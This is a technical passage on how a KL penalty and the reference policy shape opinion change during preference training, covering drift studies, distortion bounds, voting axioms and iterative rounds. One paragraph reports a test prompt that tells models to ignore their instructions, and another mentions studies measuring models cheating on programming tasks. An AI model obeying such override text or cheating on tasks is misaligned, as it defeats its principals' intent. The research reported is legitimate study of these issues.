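To create a stronger signal, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer always won, and in the other the opposing answer always won. Averaged over the 11 topics, the probability of the winning stance changed by these amounts:

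| Starting model | Winning stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B after WildChat | support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B after WildChat | oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-3B after Alpaca | support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3-3B after Alpaca | oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

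Bhatia and colleagues list identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on Alpaca. One set is probably a copying error, so the last two rows could belong to either model.

DPO has a reference policy in its loss, yet it moved the WildChat-trained models by far the most. On immigration, it raised Llama's probability of support by 0.53 when the preference data favored support, and its probability of opposition by 0.46 when the data favored opposition. The researchers argue that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already favors but moves only partway toward one it doesn't. Qwen fits this description, since its probability of support on immigration rose by 0.56 and its probability of opposition by only 0.16. Llama fits it less well, because its average shift was larger toward opposition, and on abortion its probability of opposition rose by 0.90.

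They attribute the pattern to DPO's training signal, which they think is strongest when the reference already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But DPO starts with the same 50% prediction for every comparison, so each has the same initial weight, and the asymmetry in Qwen must have another cause.

A model's opinions can change little even without a KL penalty. Training with SimPO, which has no reference policy, increased Llama's support by 0.17 on average but its opposition by only 0.01, a gap that resembles a status-quo advantage. Varying SimPO's margin had little effect on the drift. The low learning rate is another plausible cause, since small steps keep any model close to where it started.

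PPO barely moved the WildChat-trained models in either direction, and Bhatia and colleagues think the KL penalty is the likely reason. When they varied β, the penalty's weight, the model stayed near the reference at a large β and drifted further at smaller values, so the penalty does restrain PPO to some extent.

But the penalty alone is too weak to explain a drift of zero. If the reward model predicted the winning stance with just 75% confidence, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would multiply that stance's odds by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Either the reward model learned almost nothing about stances from one pass through fewer than 10,000 pairs, or PPO stopped far short of the optimum.

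The results after training on Alpaca support the same conclusion. With the same β, PPO increased opposition by 0.36 on average, and by 0.54 on economic and social policy, so a coefficient of 0.05 doesn't prevent large changes of opinion.

For DPO, the researchers report that smaller values of β led to less drift, the opposite of what the formula for the optimum implies. A small β could slow learning, because early in training the gradient from each comparison is proportional to β. But the optimizers most developers use rescale each step, which largely cancels this effect. The DPO runs are therefore hard to interpret as evidence about how the reference policy affects drift.

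### Reversing an opinion the model already has

One side always won in the synthetic comparisons, so they can't show how a model responds to a close vote. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the vote directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys where the most common answers among Democrats and Republicans fell on opposite sides of the scale. They generated 25 rewordings of each question and built 11 training sets, raising the share of examples with the Democrats' answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did the same for people with more versus less education, and for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

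The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B along five paths, all of which began with SFT:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

*GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method. In these experiments, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training reinforced the ones with above-average rewards. DPO used a β of 0.1, with a frozen copy of the previous stage's model as the reference. GRPO had no KL penalty, which makes the two useful to compare.

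The main outcome was the *agreement score*, the share of questions on which a model gave the first group's most common answer, out of those on which it gave either group's. On questions covered in training, the models usually ended up more one-sided than their data. For Llama on the party questions, the score exceeded the imbalance in the data by an average of 14 points after SFT alone, 18 points after SFT and DPO, and only 0.2 points after SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order.

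Part of this excess arises because the score counts only the model's most probable answer, so a model that reproduced a 70–30 split perfectly on every question would score 100%. When Liu and colleagues used the full distribution of answers instead, the excess shrank, especially for SFT, but some remained. On average, it disappeared when models reasoned before they answered. On questions that training hadn't covered, the models generally followed the data without exaggerating it.

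The researchers then tested how easily further training could remove an opinion. They started with 11 SFT versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT brought every version to an even balance when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. But after DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to their starting points. For DPO to bring a model with an extreme preference to an even balance, the data had to contain a clear majority of opposing answers.

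The answer favored by the reference policy behaves as a default option should. At β = 0.1, for example, if the reference policy favors one answer over another by 99 to 1, the other answer needs 61% of the preference votes to overcome those odds.

Yet GRPO produced similar results without a penalty, except from the most extreme starting point. When the data are balanced, both answers get the same reward on average, so the reward doesn't favor moving away from the model's starting split. When the data favor the rival answer, GRPO can still fail to shift the model because it trains only on answers the model generates. If the model gives the rival answer 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight answers will contain it, and at 0.1%, only 0.8% will. In the remaining groups, every answer gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

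Combining DPO with GRPO made opinions even harder to remove. After SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 Qwen versions and 8 OLMo versions couldn't reach an even balance with any mixture of data in the final stage. DPO leaves models very confident in their answers, so GRPO probably had few alternative answers to learn from. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why this training sequence exaggerated the data so little.

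SFT erased old opinions, but its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of training without a reference. A DPO run at SFT's learning rate might also have moved further from its starting point.

### Traces of earlier opinions

An opinion that later training has reversed can still affect the model. Liu and colleagues studied Llama models that leaned Republican after a first stage of training and Democratic after a second. When they halved the second stage's changes to the models' parameters, the models switched to the Republican answer on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. Models that had leaned Democratic after both stages switched on only 1%.

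Early training also affected how models responded to a prompt that told them to ignore their instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among two-stage models that ended up leaning Democratic, those that had been neutral after the first stage complied on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for those that had leaned Democratic from the start. Two reference models can therefore have the same opinions but differ in how easily someone can change those opinions later.

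Opinions can also pass from one model to another through data that contain no opinions. The researchers had opinionated Llama models answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models shifted toward their teacher's opinions. Removing political questions from a dataset like WildChat might therefore not keep GPT-3.5's opinions out of the next reference policy.

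### Evidence from larger training pipelines

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports similar inertia in much larger models. Researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had gone through every stage of training. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests of, for example, how often they complied with harmful requests or cheated on a programming task. The researchers warn against applying this result to other model families. The tests also measured safety, not opinions, and a later training stage that wasn't designed to change these behaviors might leave them unchanged with or without a KL penalty.

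Preference training can change behavior considerably in Ai2's open models. *Where do LLM values come from* follows Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through each training stage and finds that SFT made it safer while DPO made it less safe. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a measure of bias in Olmo-3-7B rises from 35.8% after SFT to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), DPO more than doubles the effect of a user's stated opinion on whether OLMo 3.1 32B agrees, from 19 to 42 points.

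These studies measured different behaviors, but all three found a large change at the DPO stage, where the loss normally includes a reference policy. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one. If Ai2 built the preference pairs for these models in a similar way, the preferred answers may have differed from the rejected ones more consistently than in UltraFeedback.

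Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models already represent several distinct moral categories, and that later training selectively changes these representations rather than creating them. SFT may therefore mostly bring out some of the positions that a model has already picked up from its pretraining text.

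### How much of the inertia comes from the penalty

For DPO, most of the inertia that Bhatia and colleagues observed seems to come from the data. On immigration, training on UltraFeedback raised support by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10. Training on the synthetic comparisons, with the same β and learning rate, raised support by 0.53 or opposition by 0.46, depending on which side the data favored. The synthetic dataset was less than a sixth the size of UltraFeedback, so longer training can't explain the larger shifts.

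The causes are harder to separate for PPO. Synthetic comparisons that always favored support on immigration didn't increase it, while UltraFeedback raised it by 0.11. The UltraFeedback run had more than six times as many steps, which may have mattered more than the content of the comparisons. The runs with different values of β show that the penalty has some effect, but it probably isn't the main reason opinions moved so little. Opinions also changed little under SimPO, which uses no reference policy, and PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model a long way at the same β.

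At the small values of β in these experiments, the penalty can change which answer comes first only when the vote is fairly close and the reference strongly favors one answer. For instance, if the reference favors one answer by 9 to 1 and β is 0.1, the other answer needs 55.5% of the vote instead of 50%.

Liu and colleagues tested mixtures of 50% and 60% but nothing between them, so their experiment couldn't detect an advantage of that size. A direct test would train the same model on the same close votes at several values of β, including zero, with everything else fixed. Until someone runs that test, a developer who wants preference training to change a model's opinions has more reason to collect comparisons between responses that differ in opinion than to lower β.

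## A three-answer election in which the reference excludes the best answer

With only two answers and a small β, the reference can decide only close votes, but a third answer can give it much more influence. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) construct an election in which the reference almost never gives the best answer, so training that stays near the reference has to choose between the other two. RLHF picks the worse one, and users get a tiny fraction of the benefit they could have had.

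### The election

Suppose someone asks how to get from an airport into the city. Answer A recommends a slow bus, answer B a helicopter, and answer C a train line that opened after the developers collected the reference's training text. *Utility* measures how much an answer is worth to a user, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all users want the train, would get a little use from the bus and can't afford the helicopter. Another 0.03% would get use only from the helicopter.

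| Answer | Utility to the majority | Utility to the minority | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bus) | 0.1 | 0 | about 0.1 |
| B (helicopter) | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| C (train) | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 |

Voters sometimes choose the answer they value less. Each voter follows their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers is s times the difference in utility, where s is the *sharpness* of voters' choices. At s = 10, a voter picks a worthless answer over a perfect one about once in 22,000 comparisons.

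In a direct vote between the bus and the helicopter, the bus gets 73.1%. Both lose heavily to the train, but the helicopter loses by slightly less:

- The bus wins 0.0273% of its votes against the train. Members of the majority who choose it against their own interest supply 0.0123%. The minority, who don't care about either, split evenly and supply 0.015%.
- The helicopter wins 0.0345%. The minority supplies 0.03%, and members of the majority who choose against their own interest supply 0.0045%.

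Rewards follow Borda scores, so they depend on which rivals an answer was compared with. If A and B are each compared with C more than about 6,400 times for every time they are compared with each other, B gets the higher reward. When nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted rewards imply that 56% of voters prefer the helicopter (B) to the bus (A), but the true figure is 27%. No three rewards can reproduce all three vote shares here, and the fit is less accurate on the pair that rarely appears in the data.

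Without a limit on KL divergence, this error would do no harm, because C has by far the highest reward and the policy would always give it. Gölz and colleagues use a fixed limit instead of a penalty. The two are equivalent in that a policy optimal under the penalty is also optimal among all policies no further from the reference.

Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between A and B, apart from a vanishing share for C, and the limit on KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.693. That is just enough to move all the probability to A or all of it to B. Raising C to any noticeable share would require a far larger divergence. RLHF therefore puts almost all the probability on B, for an average utility of 0.0003. Always giving A would yield about 0.1, or 333 times as much. DPO has the same optimum, so it also favors B.

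The full proof uses slightly different numbers. The minority makes up 10/(10 + e^s) of the population, or 0.045% at s = 10, which makes A about 220 times as good as B. The proof also compares all answers equally often but includes at least 4e^s copies of C, or about 88,000. A language model can produce that many wordings of a single answer, so a set of comparisons could become this lopsided by accident.

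### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by *distortion*. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best policy within the KL limit to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume unlimited comparisons, so any loss comes from the method and not from a shortage of data.

They prove that RLHF's distortion under a KL limit can grow exponentially in s. If developers select particular pairs to compare, instead of drawing the two answers independently, it has no upper limit at any s. For *Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, they prove that distortion is at most

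(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 once s is larger than about 4. This holds for any reference, any KL limit and any way of choosing the comparisons, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

The KL limit causes RLHF's exponential losses. Without it, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda score, and Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion grows no faster than s². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers this bound to about s for elections in which every voter ranks all the answers.

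The next table compares these results. The last column gives the loss in the airport election if the bus is worth 1/s to the majority, as in the full proof, and the minority is just large enough to put B ahead. At s = 10, the bus is still worth 0.1 and the minority is about 0.016% of voters.

| Sharpness s | Chance of choosing a worthless answer over a perfect one | Nash learning, worst case | Borda rule without a KL limit, upper bound | RLHF in the airport election |
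|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 641 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 7.5 | 15.0 | about 63,000 |

Gölz and colleagues use the 1% rate in the first row to illustrate their bound for Nash learning, and consider the resulting bound of 2.3 quite reasonable for a worst case. At the same rate, RLHF leaves users worse off by a factor of six in the airport election, which is serious but far smaller than the enormous losses in the lower rows.

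Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that more reliable voters lead to worse results because their choices show which answer they prefer but no longer show how strongly. Someone who chooses the bus over the helicopter 73% of the time probably sees only a small difference between them. If the same person chose the bus 99.99% of the time at a higher s, the difference could be small or large.

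### Nash learning as a game between two policies

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning in 2023. It treats training as a game rather than reducing the votes to one reward per answer. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen voter picks the better answer. A policy's payoff is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. Both sides have the same options, so the equilibrium policy wins at least as often as it loses against every opponent.

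If one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the earlier vote on what to cook, it would choose chili, which beats both rivals, although risotto has the highest Borda score. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which each answer loses to another. The equilibrium policy then mixes the answers. Kim and colleagues cite this case as a reason to use the game, because always giving the Borda winner hides the lack of consensus.

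Voting theorists call this solution a *maximal lottery*, which *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* traces to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Researchers who study learning from pairwise choices call it the *von Neumann winner*, after John von Neumann, whose minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

Under a KL limit, both players have to stay within the permitted distance of the reference, which in the airport election leaves them only the bus and the helicopter. The bus wins 73% of the direct votes between the two, so the equilibrium policy always recommends it. Votes against the train have no effect, however many the data contain.

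Gölz and colleagues' proof of the general bound is short:

1. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Call this slope L, and let ℓ be the curve's average slope between 0 and s, which is smaller. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the chance that a voter chooses the answer worth u, minus one half, is at most s·(L·u − ℓ·v).
2. This expression is linear in the utilities, so averaging over voters and answers preserves it. The share of votes that one policy wins against another, minus one half, is at most s·(L·U₁ − ℓ·U₂), where U₁ and U₂ are the two policies' average utilities.
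3. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of the votes against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Therefore 0 ≤ L·U(Nash) − ℓ·U(best).
4. Rearranging gives U(best)/U(Nash) ≤ L/ℓ, which equals the bound stated above.

RLHF has no counterpart to the third step. The RLHF policy has the highest expected reward within the limit, but it can lose a direct vote to another permitted policy, as the helicopter does to the bus. The argument also works for other measures of distance, because it requires only that the permitted policies form a closed, convex set.

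No method can beat this bound if each voter supplies one comparison. Suppose s is 10 and there are a great many answers. A minority of 4.8% values one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every pair ties at 50–50, so the votes don't show which answer is special. Yet its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other answer. Asking each voter for several comparisons could reveal the minority, but Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer.

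### The default under Nash learning

Nash learning doesn't remove the reference's advantage. In the penalized version of the game, each player's payoff falls by β times its own divergence from the reference and rises by β times its opponent's. At the equilibrium, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(m/β), where m is the answer's average margin of victory against the equilibrium policy. With two answers, the difference between their margins is always 2p − 1, where p is the rival's share of the vote. Therefore

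π(rival)/π(established) = (1/R) · exp((2p − 1)/β),

and the required majority is 1/2 + (β · ln R)/2.

In the cursive example, where R is 9, the rival needs 61% of the vote at β = 0.1, compared with 55.5% under RLHF. At β = 0.5 it would need an impossible 105%, so even a unanimous vote would leave the established answer with 55% of the output. A margin of victory cannot exceed 1, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward can grow without limit as a vote approaches unanimity. A developer who switched from RLHF to Nash learning and left β unchanged would therefore make the default harder to displace. The developer could correct this by lowering β to a value that suits the new scale.

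### The loss that distortion doesn't count

In the airport election, Nash learning has a distortion of 1, the best possible score, but its users take the bus. Their average utility is 0.1, when the train would have given them almost 1. Distortion doesn't measure this loss because it compares each method only with policies inside the KL limit.

The helicopter policy falls short of the train by about 0.9994. The limit around the reference accounts for 0.90 of this, which is the difference between the train and the bus. RLHF's mistaken choice of the helicopter accounts for the other 0.10. Most of the harm therefore comes from the limit, but the ratio of 333 measures only the mistaken choice.

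Gölz and colleagues chose this benchmark because they want to know how well each method uses the distance it is allowed from the reference, and no method could overcome a reference that rules out the best answer. But distortion therefore can't show whether a limit is too tight. With a limit of zero, every method would return the reference itself and score 1, however bad the reference was. To measure the harm a default does, one would also have to compare the result with the best policy at any distance.

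### How unlike the reference the data must be

The exponential result depends on the reference giving C almost no probability. At s = 10, the proof sets that probability below e^(−44,000), a decimal point followed by more than 19,000 zeros. Suppose the reference instead recommended the train (C) once in a million answers. With the same divergence limit of ln 2 and nearly all comparisons against C, RLHF would use most of its permitted divergence to raise the train's share to about 6.7%. Its average utility would be 0.106, compared with 0.128 for the best permitted policy, so the loss would be a factor of 1.2 instead of 333.

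The penalized version gives a similar result. At β = 0.1, C's reward lead of about 8 points multiplies its probability relative to B's by e^80, so C would dominate the output unless its reference probability was below about 10⁻³⁵. It seems unlikely that a model would assign such a low probability to any common opinion. Such probabilities are more plausible for answers that the reference lacks the knowledge or skill to write, such as a correct proof of a difficult theorem.

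In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF along these lines. One of them, Haghtalab, helped prove the original result. They attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the reference tends to give. Let M be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the comparisons to its reference probability. In what they consider a representative case, RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion of about s · M, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, the distortion is proportional to s, as it is for Nash learning.

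This is compatible with the earlier theorem because M is itself exponential in that theorem's proof, exceeding 44,000 when s is 10. If C were one in a million, M would be about 14. Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open.

The size of the mismatch in practice depends on where the answers that people compare come from. When the SFT model writes them and also serves as the reference, the two distributions match closely. For a public dataset, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute reference on the preferred answers, which brings the distributions closer together. By contrast, Ai2 used paired answers from two Qwen models rather than the SFT model for Olmo 3 Think.

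Matching the distributions means comparing only answers that the reference would give, so voters rarely see the train and rarely get to vote for it. Data from outside the reference can distort how RLHF scores the remaining answers, but it may also be the only way for a new answer to get any votes.

A simpler remedy may be to keep only the majority's choice on each pair and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that reward learning then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The train wins two contests, the bus one and the helicopter none, so the bus gets a higher reward than the helicopter. Alipour and Goyal show that the Copeland rule's distortion is also about s when there is no KL limit. However, developers need several votes on each pair to find the majority.

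### Groups within the electorate

Average utility can hide poor outcomes for a minority. For example, Nash learning recommends the bus, which is worthless to the 0.03% who want a helicopter. Brodkey and colleagues propose a version called *Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback*, which gives different groups different policies when the model has information about users, such as their saved settings. In the long run, its distortion within each group stays below the same limit of about s/2, even if the groups overlap.

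They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

Serving small groups this way takes many comparisons, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, and only one traveler in 3,333 wants the helicopter. All groups also share the same reference and KL limit, so learning that a traveler likes trains wouldn't help the model recommend one.

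### Regularization and voting axioms

Another way to judge these methods is by which axioms of voting theory they satisfy. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) proves that *regularization*, a general term for keeping a policy close to a reference, improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner. The Borda rule, and hence standard RLHF, still fails important axioms even with regularization.

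Four common axioms show where RLHF and Nash learning differ and what a penalty can change.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires, roughly, that the choice between some answers doesn't depend on voters' opinions of other answers. The airport election shows how RLHF violates it, because votes about an unavailable train determine whether travelers hear about the bus or the helicopter.

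Those votes don't affect Nash learning, but it can't satisfy every version of this axiom. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) describes three voters, two of whom prefer X to Y, so the maximal lottery always chooses X. Adding an answer Z can create a cycle, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The maximal lottery then chooses each answer with probability one third, so adding Z raises Y's probability from zero.

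A KL penalty can soften this effect. With a reference that gives all available answers equal probability, Y's share rises from 3.4% to 33.3% at β = 0.1. At β = 1, it falls from 41.7% to 33.3%, as expected when a competitor appears.

*Population consistency* means that if two groups of voters would each produce the same policy, the combined group would produce it too. The regularized equilibrium, which Nash learning reaches under a KL penalty, satisfies this because an answer's margin of victory in the combined group is an average of its margins in the two groups. RLHF with Bradley–Terry rewards also satisfies it if both groups judge the same mixture of answers, so this axiom doesn't distinguish the two methods.

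The usual form of *Pareto optimality* requires that an answer have zero probability if everyone prefers another. No KL-penalized method can satisfy this, because any answer with nonzero probability under the reference keeps nonzero probability. A weaker requirement is that the unanimously preferred answer gain at least as much probability, relative to the reference, as the other answer. The regularized equilibrium meets this requirement if each voter ranks the answers consistently.

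A *strategy-proof* method gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences. A penalty makes a method approximately strategy-proof by limiting how far any vote can move the policy. A model that always copied its reference would be perfectly strategy-proof, and it would also satisfy independence and population consistency, because votes would have no effect. A larger β can therefore bring a method closer to satisfying these axioms, but it does so by strengthening the default, which makes the method less neutral between the established answer and its rivals.

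## Repeated training rounds: when each model becomes the next default

Developers usually run more than one round of preference training. After each round, they collect new comparisons, often between answers from the model they have just trained, and train again. If they use a KL penalty, they must choose a reference policy for each round. That choice affects whether old comparisons still influence the model after the people who made them have changed their minds.

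### Llama 2-Chat's five versions

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early case in which Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2-Chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators supplied new comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in all. Before each new version, Meta collected comparisons between the latest models' answers, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on.

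Up to V4, Meta relied on *rejection sampling*, which has no KL penalty. The latest model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer. The latest model still acts as a default, because an answer can't be selected unless the model writes it, and one that has disappeared from its output can't come back. Suppose a model answers no to cursive lessons 10% of the time, and the reward model scores every no above every yes. If the model writes ten answers per prompt, at least one of them will be no 65% of the time. A model that copied the selected answers exactly would therefore answer no 65% of the time, and more than 99.99% of the time after a second round. The size of the majority of raters who prefer no makes no difference as long as the reward model ranks no first.

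This may have happened with V3. Meta trained it only on samples from V2, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions, and it reports a considerable improvement without giving figures. Meta sampled only from its largest model and trained the smaller ones on those samples, so they picked up its tendencies.

After V4, Meta added a PPO stage with a KL penalty. It set β to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Meta also rescaled the rewards, so these values can't be used directly in the formula for the required majority. If the rescaled rewards were close to the Bradley–Terry scale, reference odds of 9 to 1 would require a majority of 50.5% at the larger β and 50.3% at the smaller.

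Meta calls the reference the "original policy". If this was the model PPO started from, as is usual, rejection sampling had already trained it toward the kinds of responses that earlier votes favored.

### What each scheme remembers

Let r_t be the reward that developers learn from the votes in round t. With a *fixed reference*, every round returns to the same model π_0, and the optimum after round T is

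π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(r_T(y)/β).

Only the original model and the latest voters affect the result. With a *moving reference*, the output of each round becomes the reference for the next:

1. The first round gives π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(r_1(y)/β).
2. The second round multiplies this by exp(r_2(y)/β), which gives π_2(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp((r_1(y) + r_2(y))/β).
3. After T rounds, π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp((r_1(y) + … + r_T(y))/β).

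The votes from the first round count as much as those from the last, and they never expire.

Suppose developers hold three votes on cursive, starting from a model that says yes 90% of the time. In the first two rounds 70% of voters prefer no, and in the third 70% prefer yes. The model then says no this often:

| Round | Voters who prefer no | Fixed, β = 1 | Moving, β = 1 | Fixed, β = 0.1 | Moving, β = 0.1 |
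|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 70% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 30% | 4.5% | 20.6% | 0.002% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.1, the model with a fixed reference switches almost entirely to yes when opinion changes. With a moving reference, the third vote only cancels the second, so the model keeps answering no. Yes would need 81% of the third vote to make up half of the model's answers, compared with 44.5% under a fixed reference. After ten rounds in which 70% preferred no, yes would need 99.97% with a moving reference.

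The obstacle may be even greater in practice. After the second round, the model with the moving reference outputs yes about once in 2.5 million answers. A method that trains on the model's own answers would almost never have a yes to reward. Liu and colleagues had this problem with GRPO. But if training stops short of the optimum, yes would be more common than this.

A moving reference does have an advantage when opinion is stable. With a fixed reference at β = 1, the answer preferred by a steady 70% majority stays at 20.6% of the output, however many rounds are run. With a moving reference, it would reach 58.5% in the third round. Even a 52% majority would overcome the 90–10 start in 28 rounds. If each round is a fresh, noisy sample of the same opinion, adding up the rewards resembles how a statistician combines evidence, and the original corpus counts for less as votes accumulate.

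But adding up rewards also shrinks the minority's share of the output. If the original reference were evenly split and β = 0.1, two more rounds would raise a 55% majority's share from 88% to 99.8%.

Even with a fixed reference, old votes can still influence the model through the reward model's training data. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons, old and new. If developers pooled equal numbers of comparisons from the three cursive votes, 56.7% would favor no. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the model would then answer no 62% of the time, even though 70% of the latest voters prefer yes.

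### Updating the reference within a training run

Developers also move the reference during a single run, while the votes stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "stale reference" problem, in which training moves the policy away from a fixed reference and the penalty grows until it prevents further improvement. Nvidia's ProRL (2025), a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs on tasks with checkable answers, periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy.

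*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO in two ways. A *hard update* replaces the reference with the current policy after a set number of training steps. A *soft update* blends the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step. In the paper's Llama 3 experiments, each soft update gave the current policy a weight of 80% and the old reference 20%. After nine steps, the original SFT model's remaining share of the reference was below one part in a million.

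If training reached the optimum before each hard update, n rounds on the same votes would give π_0(y) · exp(n·r(y)/β), before normalizing. Training against a fixed reference with a penalty of β/n has the same optimum. In the cursive vote at β = 1, ten such rounds would lower the required majority from 90% to 55.5%. By this reasoning, developers could choose a smaller β instead of repeating rounds.

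Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β was not enough to match the results of updating the reference. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue at various values of β and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Fixed and updated references produced similar quality when the trained model stayed close to the SFT model, but as it moved further away, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference. The researchers suspect that ordinary DPO can get stuck lowering the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers, which makes unrelated text more likely. Updating the reference strengthens the training signal again and may let the model recover. If so, the difference comes from the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum ignores.

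On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges chat answers, ordinary DPO raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 8.5% to 18.2%. Soft and hard updates raised it to 27.3% and 27.7%. For a Llama 3 model that Meta had already tuned for chat, the gains over DPO were only about three percentage points. These tests measure the quality of answers, so they can't show whether the updated models represented anyone's opinions better.

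A compromise between the two schemes is to penalize distance from both the original model and the current one. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, prove that two such penalties are equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the two models. If w is the weight on the original model, the optimum is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_0(y)^w · π_t(y)^(1 − w) · exp(r(y)/β).

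They designed this for updates within one run, but the same formula could govern successive rounds of voting. Substituting each round's result into the next gives

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp([r_T(y) + (1 − w)·r_(T−1)(y) + (1 − w)²·r_(T−2)(y) + …]/β).

The original model keeps its full weight, while each earlier vote fades by a factor of 1 − w per round. A w of 1 gives the fixed reference, and a w of 0 gives the moving one. In the third cursive vote at β = 0.1, a w of 0.5 cuts the share of "no" answers to 1.3%, but a w of 0.1 leaves it at 97.9%. When w is at least ½, a reversal of equal size always outweighs all the earlier votes together, because their combined weight is at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 1.

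He and colleagues tested PPO with both penalties on helpfulness prompts, and a judge model chose its answers over ordinary PPO's about 59% of the time. They see this as evidence that a fixed reference can prevent training from reaching good answers that the original model rarely gave.

### Voters from nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to the cursive example, but with the writing of people from much earlier periods. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, laws and newspapers, and trained Llama 3 models further on the text of each century. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 examples chosen to reveal no particular period or moral view. This produced 18 models, two for each of nine centuries.

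These models stood in for human voters. At each time step, the model for one century chose between two answers to each moral question, and the researchers used its choices to train another model with RLHF or DPO. Training continued from the model aligned with the previous century in the *iterative* version, and restarted from the initial model in the *independent* version. RLHF and DPO normally use the starting model as the reference, so the iterative version roughly corresponds to a moving reference and the independent version to a fixed one.

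The researchers measured how closely the trained model's answers matched those of the century it was supposed to follow, across 19 dimensions of morality and worldview. They also tested training on forecasts, which extend the trend of earlier votes into the future. A perfect total score is 8:

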